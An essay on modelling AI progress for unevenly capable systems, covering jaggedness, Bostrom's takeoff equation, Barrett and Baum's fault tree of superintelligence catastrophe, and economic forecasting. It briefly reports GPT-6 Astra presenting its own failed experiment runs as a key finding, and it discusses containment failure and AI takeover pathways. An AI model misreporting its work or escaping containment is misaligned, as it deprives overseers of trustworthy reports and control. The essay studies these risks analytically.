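# Modelling AI progress without assuming human-level generality

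## What it means to model progress in partly capable AI

A model of AI progress describes how the abilities of AI systems change over time and what drives the change. Economists, forecasters and policymakers use such models to estimate which work machines will take over, how soon, and with what effect on output and jobs. Many of the best-known models start from a machine that matches people at all kinds of work, or estimate when one will arrive. Other models instead cover systems that are better than people at some work and worse at other work, which is a fair description of every AI system so far.

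An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer a day later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a trial of six leading models on ordinary work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. A forecaster will conclude that few intellectual jobs are safe if they look only at the proof, and that most are safe if they look only at the office trial. An average of the two results would not describe how well AI did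 at either kind of work.

### The "human-level" milestone

The difficulty predates these systems. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, observed that people debating whether AI might improve itself explosively, or whether automation would cause mass unemployment, relied on theories of progress that they rarely specified in enough detail to check. The forecasters he reviewed mostly asked when "human-level AI" would arrive. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, trace surveys on that question back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series in London and most of them thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away.

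Brundage objected that AI already far exceeded people in some areas, so there was no single point at which it would reach human level. He argued that anticipating unemployment requires anticipating progress that "falls short of, exceeds, or is orthogonal to" human level. Software that drafts contracts worse than a lawyer may still change whom a law firm hires. A system far above human level may win customers that one at human level would not. Some progress can't be measured against human level at all. For example, Brundage counted it as an advance when a non-expert could get the same performance from a system that had previously needed a graduate student to set it up.

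The milestone is also vaguer than it looks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 45 years. When asked when AI would outperform people at all jobs, a question meant to be logically equivalent, they gave a median of 120 years. The 75-year gap suggests that the respondents did not have a single event in mind.

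In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead asked 164 attendees of three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly perform. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. This question is an improvement because AI can begin to affect the economy at any share. But respondents had to estimate the percentage without a list of the tasks, and a percentage does not show which tasks AI will be able to perform first. Brundage thought that a plausible sequence in which tasks become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers even without dates.

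The paper is best read as a list of requirements for such a model. He did not build one himself, and the paper contains no fitted equation or projection. He cautioned against borrowing models from the AI-risk literature, because they often start from an agent that is already at human level in certain domains and so are poorly suited to economic questions.

### Terms

Human-level generality is the ability of one system to do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Brundage illustrated the need for a single system with a customer service job that requires both language and perception. One program with impressive language and another with impressive vision are not equivalent to a worker, because somebody still has to combine them. The definition covers only cognitive work, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do a physical task such as folding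 a towel.

A partially capable system matches or beats people at some tasks and falls short at others, whatever its average level. To describe one, a modeller needs a capability profile, which gives its level on each of several abilities rather than one overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, assesses systems on ten cognitive domains taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. Current systems score highly unevenly across these domains, and long-term memory is among their weakest.

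The usual word for this unevenness is jaggedness, meaning large differences in an AI system's performance between tasks that look equally hard to people. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, wrote on social media on 25 July 2024 of "jagged intelligence", meaning that language models could solve complex mathematical problems but still get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The management scholar Ethan Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it, and O'Toole thinks the paper was probably the inspiration. The paper reported a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

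Jaggedness matters to forecasters because it weakens the inference from one skill to similar skills. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that one skill can often predict similar ones in humans, but that this fails for AI. For example, an accountancy exam is informative about a human candidate largely because it predicts how they will perform beyond the exam.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, has put the idea into mathematics. He lays tasks out along a line and scatters at random the points where the AI knows the correct answer. Between two neighbouring points *a* and *b* the AI has to interpolate. Gans assumes that correct answers wander along the line like a random walk, which makes the expected squared error at a task *x* equal to

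(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. Now suppose gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average gap is 5 metres, but if a user's tasks are equally likely to fall anywhere along the line, 80% of them fall in an 8-metre gap, so the average gap around a task is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the density of known points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and halves the average error, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gaps.

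So the average can rise while failures keep surprising people, but the two may not always go together. Relative unevenness necessarily persists in the baseline model because new knowledge arrives everywhere at the same rate, whereas a company can aim its training at the gaps it knows about.

It helps to distinguish a task, which is a type of work such as reviewing a contract, from an instance, which is one performance of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. "AI can solve open problems" is therefore true of the task, but the model fully solved roughly 6% of the instances. That rate is extraordinary for research mathematics but would be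 useless for payroll.

### A chess engine, a frontier model and a household robot

"Partially capable" is distinct from "narrow" and "weak", though people often use the terms interchangeably. A narrow system is built for a single task or class of tasks, and a weak one performs badly. A chess engine is partially capable and narrow but not weak, because it beats every human player and can do nothing else. Its average level across all human work is about zero, so that average is the wrong measure of its ability.

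Frontier models in 2026 are broad but only partly capable. General language models hold the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every architecture designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Yet the same class of model fails at most complete freelance jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 real projects that took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In July 2026 the best agent passed on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

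Household robots are hard to classify as partly capable. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its machines on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never encountered. They finished 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most adults can make a bed nearly every time, so the robot attempts a range of chores but is weak at them. An earlier Figure model did better in a more controlled setting, positioning more than 90,000 metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, with extra safety barriers around it. Whether a humanoid robot counts as partly capable thus depends on the setting of the task and the standard used to judge it, and a modeller has to state both.

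### Why a list of abilities is not enough

Even a detailed capability profile describes only one moment. A progress model also describes how the profile changes and what drives the change. Brundage found that almost all the work he examined lacked this dynamic part. Researchers who built tests for AI measured present capabilities, and economists who ranked jobs by their risk of automation did much the same. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, for instance, had named social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks for the next two decades. Brundage objected that each such theory assumes a particular state of the art without modelling how it changes.

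In mathematics, a list of what AI can do may be out of date within months. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem. By May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as Alberto (2026) recounts in *The Month AI Conquered Math*. A series of snapshots is more useful than one because it shows how both the results and the systems change. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The 2024 score came from specialised theorem provers and the later ones from general models, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. These scores can't show any further progress, because 42 is the maximum.

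A progress model has to include what drives progress, not just extend a line through past scores. On tasks that demand precise movement, Playground found no measurable progress by robot systems between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold. A forecast that extended the flat line in August would have missed this jump. It came with the arrival of stronger general language models, and only a model that included them as a driver could have allowed for it.

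### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is now strongest where someone can check the answer, but people dispute how far that strength will spread. The programmer kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best possible case because the theorem is already an exact specification, mathematicians have examined it for decades, and proof-checking software is hard to cheat. In most other work, somebody has to write the specification first, which can take more effort than doing the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and whom thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to anything one can definitely test. Both treat testability as the boundary, so their disagreement is mainly about how much of the world's work people can make testable,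 and with how much effort.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that, in an October round of the Epoch trials, models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that calls for taste or discretion. For example, while running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

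Physical work lags further, despite the recent jump. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were presented in writing, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate doesn't indicate how often it would happen in real homes, but the difference between the written and simulated versions suggests that good behaviour in writing may not carry over to physical work.

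### From abilities to the economy

A forecast based on partial capability has to connect abilities, tasks, the economy, and tests of the forecast itself. The first step is to project the separate abilities in the profile. The next is to estimate when those abilities suffice for a whole task, where small gains can have abrupt effects. In Epoch's October trial, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it. By then, models could already make acceptable basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 does so at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

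Finished tasks affect the economy only through what people do with them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October theorems, though he has no doubt that some practical value would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas in them. A model that counted 372 solved problems as 372 units of output would therefore not measure their economic effect.

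Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was one of those problems. A probability alone gives forecasters little to correct after a miss like that. If they have also written down which abilities they expected to improve, and why, others can find the assumption that failed.

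## Assumptions of superintelligence risk models, and what happens when each is dropped

Two models of catastrophic AI risk have assumptions explicit enough to examine one at a time. Both concern superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in virtually every area. A forecaster who uses either model to study jobs or output also adopts its assumptions, including some that cause no problems in their original setting.

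### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how long a machine would take to become radically superintelligent once it had reached human level. He treated this separately from when machines would reach human level, because someone could expect a long wait followed by a quick ascent. The "takeoff", as he defines it, begins when the most advanced system matches a representative adult who has modern information sources and tools. It ends when the system vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

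The speed depends on a ratio:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *O* is "optimization power", the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms. He splits the effort into three parts:

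*O* = *O*(system) + *O*(project) + *O*(world)

The first part comes from the AI itself, the second from the team building it, and the third from everyone else whose work the team can use. The "crossover" is the point where the AI's own contribution exceeds the other two combined.

Bostrom works through two cases. In one, recalcitrance is a constant *k* and the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so that *O* = *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. In the other, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that *R* = 1/*I*. While outsiders supply a constant effort *c*, growth follows d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals that of the outsiders, and from then on

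d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

After the crossover, where *I* = *c*, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Solving the equation from that point gives *I*/(*I* + *c*) = ½e^(*ct*), so *I* goes to infinity as e^(*ct*) approaches 2, exactly one of the old 18-month doubling periods after the crossover. A real system would run into physical limits first. Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations, and he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, which he does not rule out.

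The result depends heavily on the shape of *R*. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) assumes that effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence. The rate of improvement then approaches a constant, so growth eventually becomes linear, without an intelligence explosion. The calculation is correct, but Benthall was wrong to write that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since Bostrom discusses diminishing returns several times.

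### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method engineers apply to nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with an accident at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Here the accident is a global catastrophe that follows in five steps: people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it sets off a series of increasingly intelligent AIs, one or more of these become superintelligent, they gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and they use that advantage disastrously.

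Six conditions have to hold together:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Further branches show different ways a condition could come about, and separate boxes mark where an intervention such as a research review board might help. Every variable is either true or false. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In some places they did not know how the conditions combine. For example, safety might require measures both before and during takeoff, or either might be enough, so they labelled that junction "AND/OR?".

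If someone supplied numbers for the tree, the chance of catastrophe would be the product of six conditional probabilities. With an invented value of 80% for each, it would be about 26%. Reducing any one of them to zero would block the path to catastrophe, so the tree is useful for finding places to intervene. However, it has no dates, and like Bostrom's equation, it doesn't include wages, prices or jobs.

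### Brundage's claim

Brundage discussed Bostrom's formulas in 2015, before Barrett and Baum published their model. He wrote that such ideas are "generally more applicable" to catastrophic risk, which researchers developed them to address, than to anticipating the economic consequences of AI, because they often assume that an agent has human-level or greater capabilities in certain domains. He added that his own ideas need not assume this.

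This claim is about which tool suits which job. He did not say that the risk models are false, and he thought future work could extend Bostrom's formulas. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book, credits the book with demolishing the "null hypothesis" that people can go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence.

The phrase "in certain domains" covers even chess engines, which are above human level at chess but aren't the starting point of anyone's takeoff model. For a risk model, it matters more whether the domains include AI research, because a machine that is good at AI research might go on to acquire the other abilities.

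Brundage's reason concerns only the starting point. The two models contain, or invite, at least five other assumptions that matter for an economic forecast.

| Assumption | Bostrom's equation | Barrett and Baum's tree | Replacement in an economic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is a single quantity | Yes | Only as a ranking | A capability profile |
| 2. The story starts at or near human level | Yes | Not on every path | Present abilities, with the human help they need |
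| 3. Abilities come together in one agent | Yes | By the end of the takeoff | Integration as a separate step |
| 4. The AI becomes the main source of improvement | After the crossover | Yes | Human effort, money and data, plus a measured contribution from AI |
| 5. Capability has effects without delay, price or demand | Leaves all three out | Has barriers, but not economic ones | An automation threshold, then diffusion |
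| 6. The worst case is what matters | Not in the equation, but a reason for studying it | Yes | A range of outcomes, and the cost of rare failures |

### Intelligence as a single quantity

Bostrom needs intelligence to be a single quantity, *I*, at one step, where he sets the AI's contribution to its own improvement equal to *I*. If *I* were a profile of separate abilities, he would have to specify which of them contribute to AI research, and gains in the others would not speed up the AI's improvement. Benthall similarly argues that an intelligence explosion requires ability only in the domains that bear on improving intelligence.

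Barrett and Baum make a weaker assumption, because they define superintelligence as being significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, which doesn't require a common scale across those respects. But their takeoff involves "successively more intelligent" AIs, so they still need some way to rank one system above another.

One of Bostrom's own examples shows how a single score can hide progress. He imagines an AI that has both a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and always uses whichever solution is better. Suppose the specialised part scores 50 and the general part climbs steadily from 10. The overall score stays at 50 until the general part passes it, then starts to rise quickly. A forecaster who recorded only the overall score would see stagnation followed by a jump, but could have anticipated the change by recording both parts' scores.

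In an economic forecast, a single score also gives weight to abilities that nobody will pay for. Brundage's example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical measure of universal intelligence, which rewards generality across all possible environments, whether or not they are economically relevant. An agent suited to a tiny fraction of those environments could still be very profitable. He suggests replacing the single score with a hierarchy that has general intelligence at the top, separate abilities such as perception and language in the middle, and individual tasks at the bottom. A modeller could keep a general factor if the data supported one, but would still have to work out what it implies for each task.

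### Starting at human level

Bostrom starts at human level because he is asking what happens next. The starting point also supports his conclusion, since he expects recalcitrance to fall at about that point. He imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. Within a few weeks it masters the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. Spare computing power could produce a similar jump, because the owners could run many more copies at once.

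In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of this chapter for an online reading group, one reader asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Roughly that happened. Developers trained language models on much of the web while the models were still far below people at most work, so a large part of the gain from reading came before human level.

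Barrett and Baum do not require AI to reach human level. One of their branches describes a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people in most respects but good at coding and AI research. The frontier models of 2026 are similar in being stronger at code than at open-ended work, though they are much broader than "specialist" suggests.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) drops the first two assumptions, that general AI will arrive and that a dangerous system must surpass people in every cognitive domain. It focuses instead on the gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. A limited system can create this gap if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither side of the gap has an agreed scale, so the gap is only a concept until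 somebody defines the units.

An economic forecast that starts at human-level AI starts too late, because AI agents were already completing some freelance projects to a client's standard in 2026, when no system was close to completing all of them. Forecasters can instead start from what current systems can do and record how much human help the systems needed for each task. Brundage points out that even a system that could reach human level in any domain might have little economic significance if experts had to spend a long time adapting it to each new one. Assuming human-level generality can therefore lead forecasters to miss effects that arrive earlier and to overstate the importance of human-level performance that depends on expensive help.

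### One agent with all the abilities

In Bostrom's diagram, a single curve represents a single system. He suggests that such a system might outgrow an organisation because its modules, unlike employees, need not have preferences of their own, so it could avoid much of the inefficiency that comes from people pursuing different goals. This unity matters a great deal in a scenario where one project takes over the world, because the same agent has to plan, persuade and build.

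Brundage's review quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson concluded that one project was unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Barrett and Baum's tree does include a path on which general intelligence emerges from a network of AIs, but the final product still surpasses people in all respects.

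Effects on employment are hard to forecast because jobs bundle tasks together. The labour economist David Autor, whom Brundage cites, emphasised cases in which one person provides several services at once, such as bringing a customer food and making conversation. Suppose one system can carry plates and another can chat. A forecaster who adds up the automatable tasks will count the whole job as automated, although no single machine can do it. But a forecaster who concludes that no jobs will be lost could also be wrong, because one waiter working with both machines might replace three, even if nobody ever combines the machines.

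Brundage suggests borrowing a model of human intelligence in which abilities help one another to develop. In a version for AI, two abilities could interact positively, when a system gains from having both, or negatively, when adding one makes the other worse. A modeller would project each ability separately and then estimate how hard it is to combine the ones a job requires. The recent success of general language models at controlling robots looks like a large positive interaction, which a modeller who treated language and movement as unrelated would have missed.

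### The AI as its own main developer

Most of the dramatic growth in Bostrom's second case comes from the crossover, the point at which the system takes over from outsiders most of the work of improving itself. Before then, the system gets steadily easier to improve, but growth is only exponential. Barrett and Baum include self-improvement in their definition of a seed AI, so without it their scenario stops at the first step.

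The premise of Bostrom's argument that Grace found most controversial was that strong progress before the crossover would either be explosive by itself or mean that the crossover was close. She gave the example of Google, which uses its own products. If Google made searching 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, it would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. A project can thus use its own output for years while most of its progress still comes from elsewhere.

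Benthall adds that a system can make its calculations more accurate or faster only up to a limit. Beyond that, it needs better data to make better predictions, and it has to collect that data from the world. This is a good reason to include data in a progress model, but it is a weaker argument against rapid progress than Benthall suggests, because the limit may be far away.

If a forecaster assumes that the crossover is near, its date determines nearly everything in the forecast, and evidence about research budgets or data is of little use. A forecaster who drops that assumption has to specify the outside terms in detail. Brundage proposes measuring human effort in quality-adjusted research years, with funding as a possible approximation. But Grace compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several indicators of technical progress and found surprisingly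 little relationship. This was one quick comparison, but it suggests that funding is a poor measure of effective effort, at least in some fields.

Brundage expected people to remain responsible for AI progress for the foreseeable future. AI systems now do part of AI research, so a forecast made today should also include *O*(system). But forecasters should set its size by measuring which research tasks AI has taken over and how much those tasks had been slowing progress.

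### From capability to economic effects

Bostrom's equation describes only how intelligence, *I*, changes, but he discusses economics elsewhere in the same chapter. For example, he considers emulations (software copies of human brains) working in a competitive market, where investors would bid up the price of computers until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy earned. He also asks how large a share of the world economy would take part in a takeoff, and notes that his diagram does not show this. Leaving out these questions would hardly matter in a takeoff lasting hours, because customers and regulators would have no time to respond.

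Barrett and Baum include containment and deterrence as barriers between what a machine can do and the effect it has. These might stop a machine from seizing control, but they have nothing to do with whether a hospital buys it.

An economic model needs demand as well as supply. Brundage asks what kinds of agent consumers are willing to be served by, at what price, and how robust the agent's skills must be, and he suggests finding out through surveys and experiments. The cost of motors and sensors also affects where automation happens, because the same robot may be worth buying only where wages are high. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could take over would be cost-effective to automate.

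A model can connect AI capability to its effects in two separate steps. The first is an automation threshold, the combination of reliability, cost and acceptance at which it pays to hand a task to AI. The second is diffusion, the spread of actual use across the tasks where AI could be used. A forecast that skips these steps will usually predict the effects too early. It may also miss sudden changes, because a small fall in price can push many tasks past the threshold at once.

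### The worst case

Barrett and Baum argue that the stakes make the possibility of superintelligence worth taking seriously even if its probability is small. Their tree therefore contains only the routes to one terrible outcome, and leaves out worlds in which AI has modest effects, such as making accountants a little more productive. Bostrom's equation doesn't assume that the outcome is good or bad, but he has a similar reason for studying fast takeoffs. People would have no time to react to one, so only earlier preparations would help.

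Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. A safety researcher can reasonably focus only on that 5%, but a model of the catastrophe is almost useless to a ministry planning training courses, which needs to know about the other 95%. A model that drops this focus gives a range of outcomes, including catastrophe, with a probability for each.

An economic model should still include a different kind of worst case. Brundage notes that an AI system may outperform people in almost every instance but fail catastrophically in the rest, in ways that no person would, which deters companies that want to avoid lawsuits. In an invented example, a system saves a firm $10 on each claim it handles, but one claim in 100,000 leads to a $2 million lawsuit. The lawsuits cost an average of $20 per claim, twice what the system saves, so the firm would be right not to use it even though its average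 accuracy would be very high. The modeller therefore needs to know how often serious failures occur in each task and what they cost.

### The objection to anchoring on present abilities

Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, argued that forecasters who start from what AI can do today will dramatically underestimate the pace, breadth and impact of progress. They tend to imagine future systems as cheaper and better versions of present ones, with a few neighbouring tasks added.

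Much of the evidence for this objection is historical. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems whose internal rules nobody had written or fully understood. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, which fitted the systems of the time but not the text and image generators that followed. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. Erdil observes that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. These were among the most important abilities nine years later, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the table's entries.

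Erdil's main economic target is an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. Applying Svanberg's 23% leaves 4.6% of tasks worth automating. AI saves 30% of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is half of total cost, so total costs fall by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil calls this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. The problem is that the estimate holds the 20% fixed for a decade, although it describes the tasks exposed to one kind of AI at one time. Doubling the exposed share would double the result, and any error in the 23% changes the result in the same proportion.

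Events since March 2025 have mostly favoured Erdil. He warned that current systems would do very poorly at remote work and robotics, and that extrapolating their scores in a straight line might make success look decades or centuries away. Performance in both areas improved sharply within about a year and a half, with gains on freelance projects and in precise robot movements.

He concedes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* partly supports this distinction. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage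 points too low. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, on tests that already existed, so their success does little to answer an objection about abilities nobody has started to measure.

A stronger version of the objection comes from people who expect AI to speed up its own development. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that any calculation based on "it can't possibly do this" becomes irrelevant. It argues against Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect gradual gains like those from earlier technologies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by both camps, the AI Futures Project side says that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. If that is right, even a careful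 record of past rates of progress will mislead, because the process that produced them will have changed.

### Generality as a result of the model

A model can drop human-level generality as a premise and still predict it as a result. Suppose a job market needs three abilities, and AI trends reach human level on them in 2, 4 and 15 years. General ability across all three then arrives in year 15, or later if combining them takes extra time. The forecast also covers the years before that, when one or two of the abilities may already be changing many jobs. A model that starts from a finished general machine can't describe those years. Some economists similarly treat full automation as the limit of a growing share of automated tasks.

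This reply is good, but it works only if the model allows AI to become general. Acemoglu's calculation doesn't, because it keeps the share of tasks exposed to AI fixed. A fixed list of tasks or a ceiling on each ability has the same effect. A modeller who makes any of these choices has replaced the assumption of generality with the opposite assumption, that AI will stay partial, perhaps without noticing.

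It also fails for an ability with no usable trend. If systems score zero on the third ability every year, the 15 in the example is a guess. For such tasks Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that the task is possible with certain resources. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so training should need no more than about 10²⁴ operations. AI developers already have that much computation, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil supposes that finding one could take up to 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous upper limit on the useful computation in evolution, and that developers have so far used at most about 10³⁰. That leaves 15 factors of ten. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them, which gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this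 to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

The resulting 10% depends heavily on spreading probability evenly over the factors of ten, and Erdil thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. It is also a forecast of human-level AI, the milestone economic forecasters were trying to avoid. His argument about the order of tasks is more useful to them. He expects AI to match people first on tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms, so scientific reasoning should come before perception and movement. That order looks right so far, since AI now solves open problems in mathematics while household robots still fail at nearly half their chores.

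The reply can also fail if the abilities affect one another's progress. Suppose the ability that arrives in year 4 of the example is AI research, and it makes all later research five times as fast. The third ability still needs 11 years of work at the old pace, but that work now takes 2.2 years, so generality arrives after about 6 years instead of 15. This is the self-improvement specialist from Barrett and Baum's tree, a partially capable system that leads to a general one. A modeller who drops the assumption that AI starts at human level may still need some version of the assumption that AI contributes to its own improvement, because dropping both would make the 15-year forecast look much safer than it is.

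Even a model that avoids these problems describes the economy only until generality arrives. It doesn't cover containment or what a general system would do with its abilities. If it gives a 10% chance of generality within six years, an economist can report that as one end of the range. For that 10%, people responsible for safety would need to work on the questions raised by Bostrom and by Barrett and Baum, starting well before anyone could tell from the economic model whether generality was coming.

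## Measuring uneven capabilities

A forecast that starts from present abilities needs a way to measure them. A single score is easy to plot against time. A capability profile contains more information, but building one requires choosing the abilities, finding tests for each and replacing tests that become too easy. The more closely the abilities rise and fall together, the less information a forecaster loses by using a single score.

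### From tasks to a general factor

Brundage's suggested hierarchy of general intelligence, abilities and tasks comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. The psychologist John Carroll had arranged human abilities in a similar hierarchy. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the link is closest between similar tests. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo noticed that some of Carroll's abilities, such as reading and visual processing, resemble subfields of AI. Brundage took up the comparison but expected an imperfect match, partly because the boundaries between AI's subfields result from decades of idiosyncratic human decisions.

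Researchers can test whether AI systems fit this hierarchy with factor analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, a standard test of AI performance. The simplest model has one factor:

*x*(*m*, *b*) = *λ*(*b*) · *g*(*m*) + *e*(*m*, *b*)

Here *x* is system *m*'s score on benchmark *b*, measured relative to the average, *g* is the system's general ability, and *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on *g*. The remainder, *e*, is the part of the score that *g* doesn't explain. If one factor is enough, the remainders on different benchmarks are unrelated. If systems that do unexpectedly well on one coding test also do unexpectedly well on the others, the data support adding a separate coding ability in the middle of the hierarchy.

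In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied a closely related method, principal component analysis, to the scores of dozens of language models on standard benchmarks. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a similar analysis in 2025 and also found a dominant general component. He called the next one "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highly on it. For their general level, these models were better than expected at agentic tasks, which involve using software over many steps, and worse at mathematics and vision. This second component explains much less of the variation, but it would matter to a company choosing a model to read scanned invoices, a task that depends on vision.

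If benchmark scores share a strong common factor, a forecaster can use a new model's results on five benchmarks to predict its score on a sixth of the same general kind fairly well. But the factor does not show that the models have one underlying ability. Across a whole school, children with bigger feet read better on average because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, most of that relationship disappears. Similarly, newer language models are usually trained with more computing power and data than older ones, which raises many scores at once. A forecaster could check how much of the common factor is due to this by comparing models released at about the same time with similar resources.

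The model of human intelligence that Brundage suggested borrowing gives another reason for caution. If abilities help one another develop, test scores will correlate even without a single general ability.

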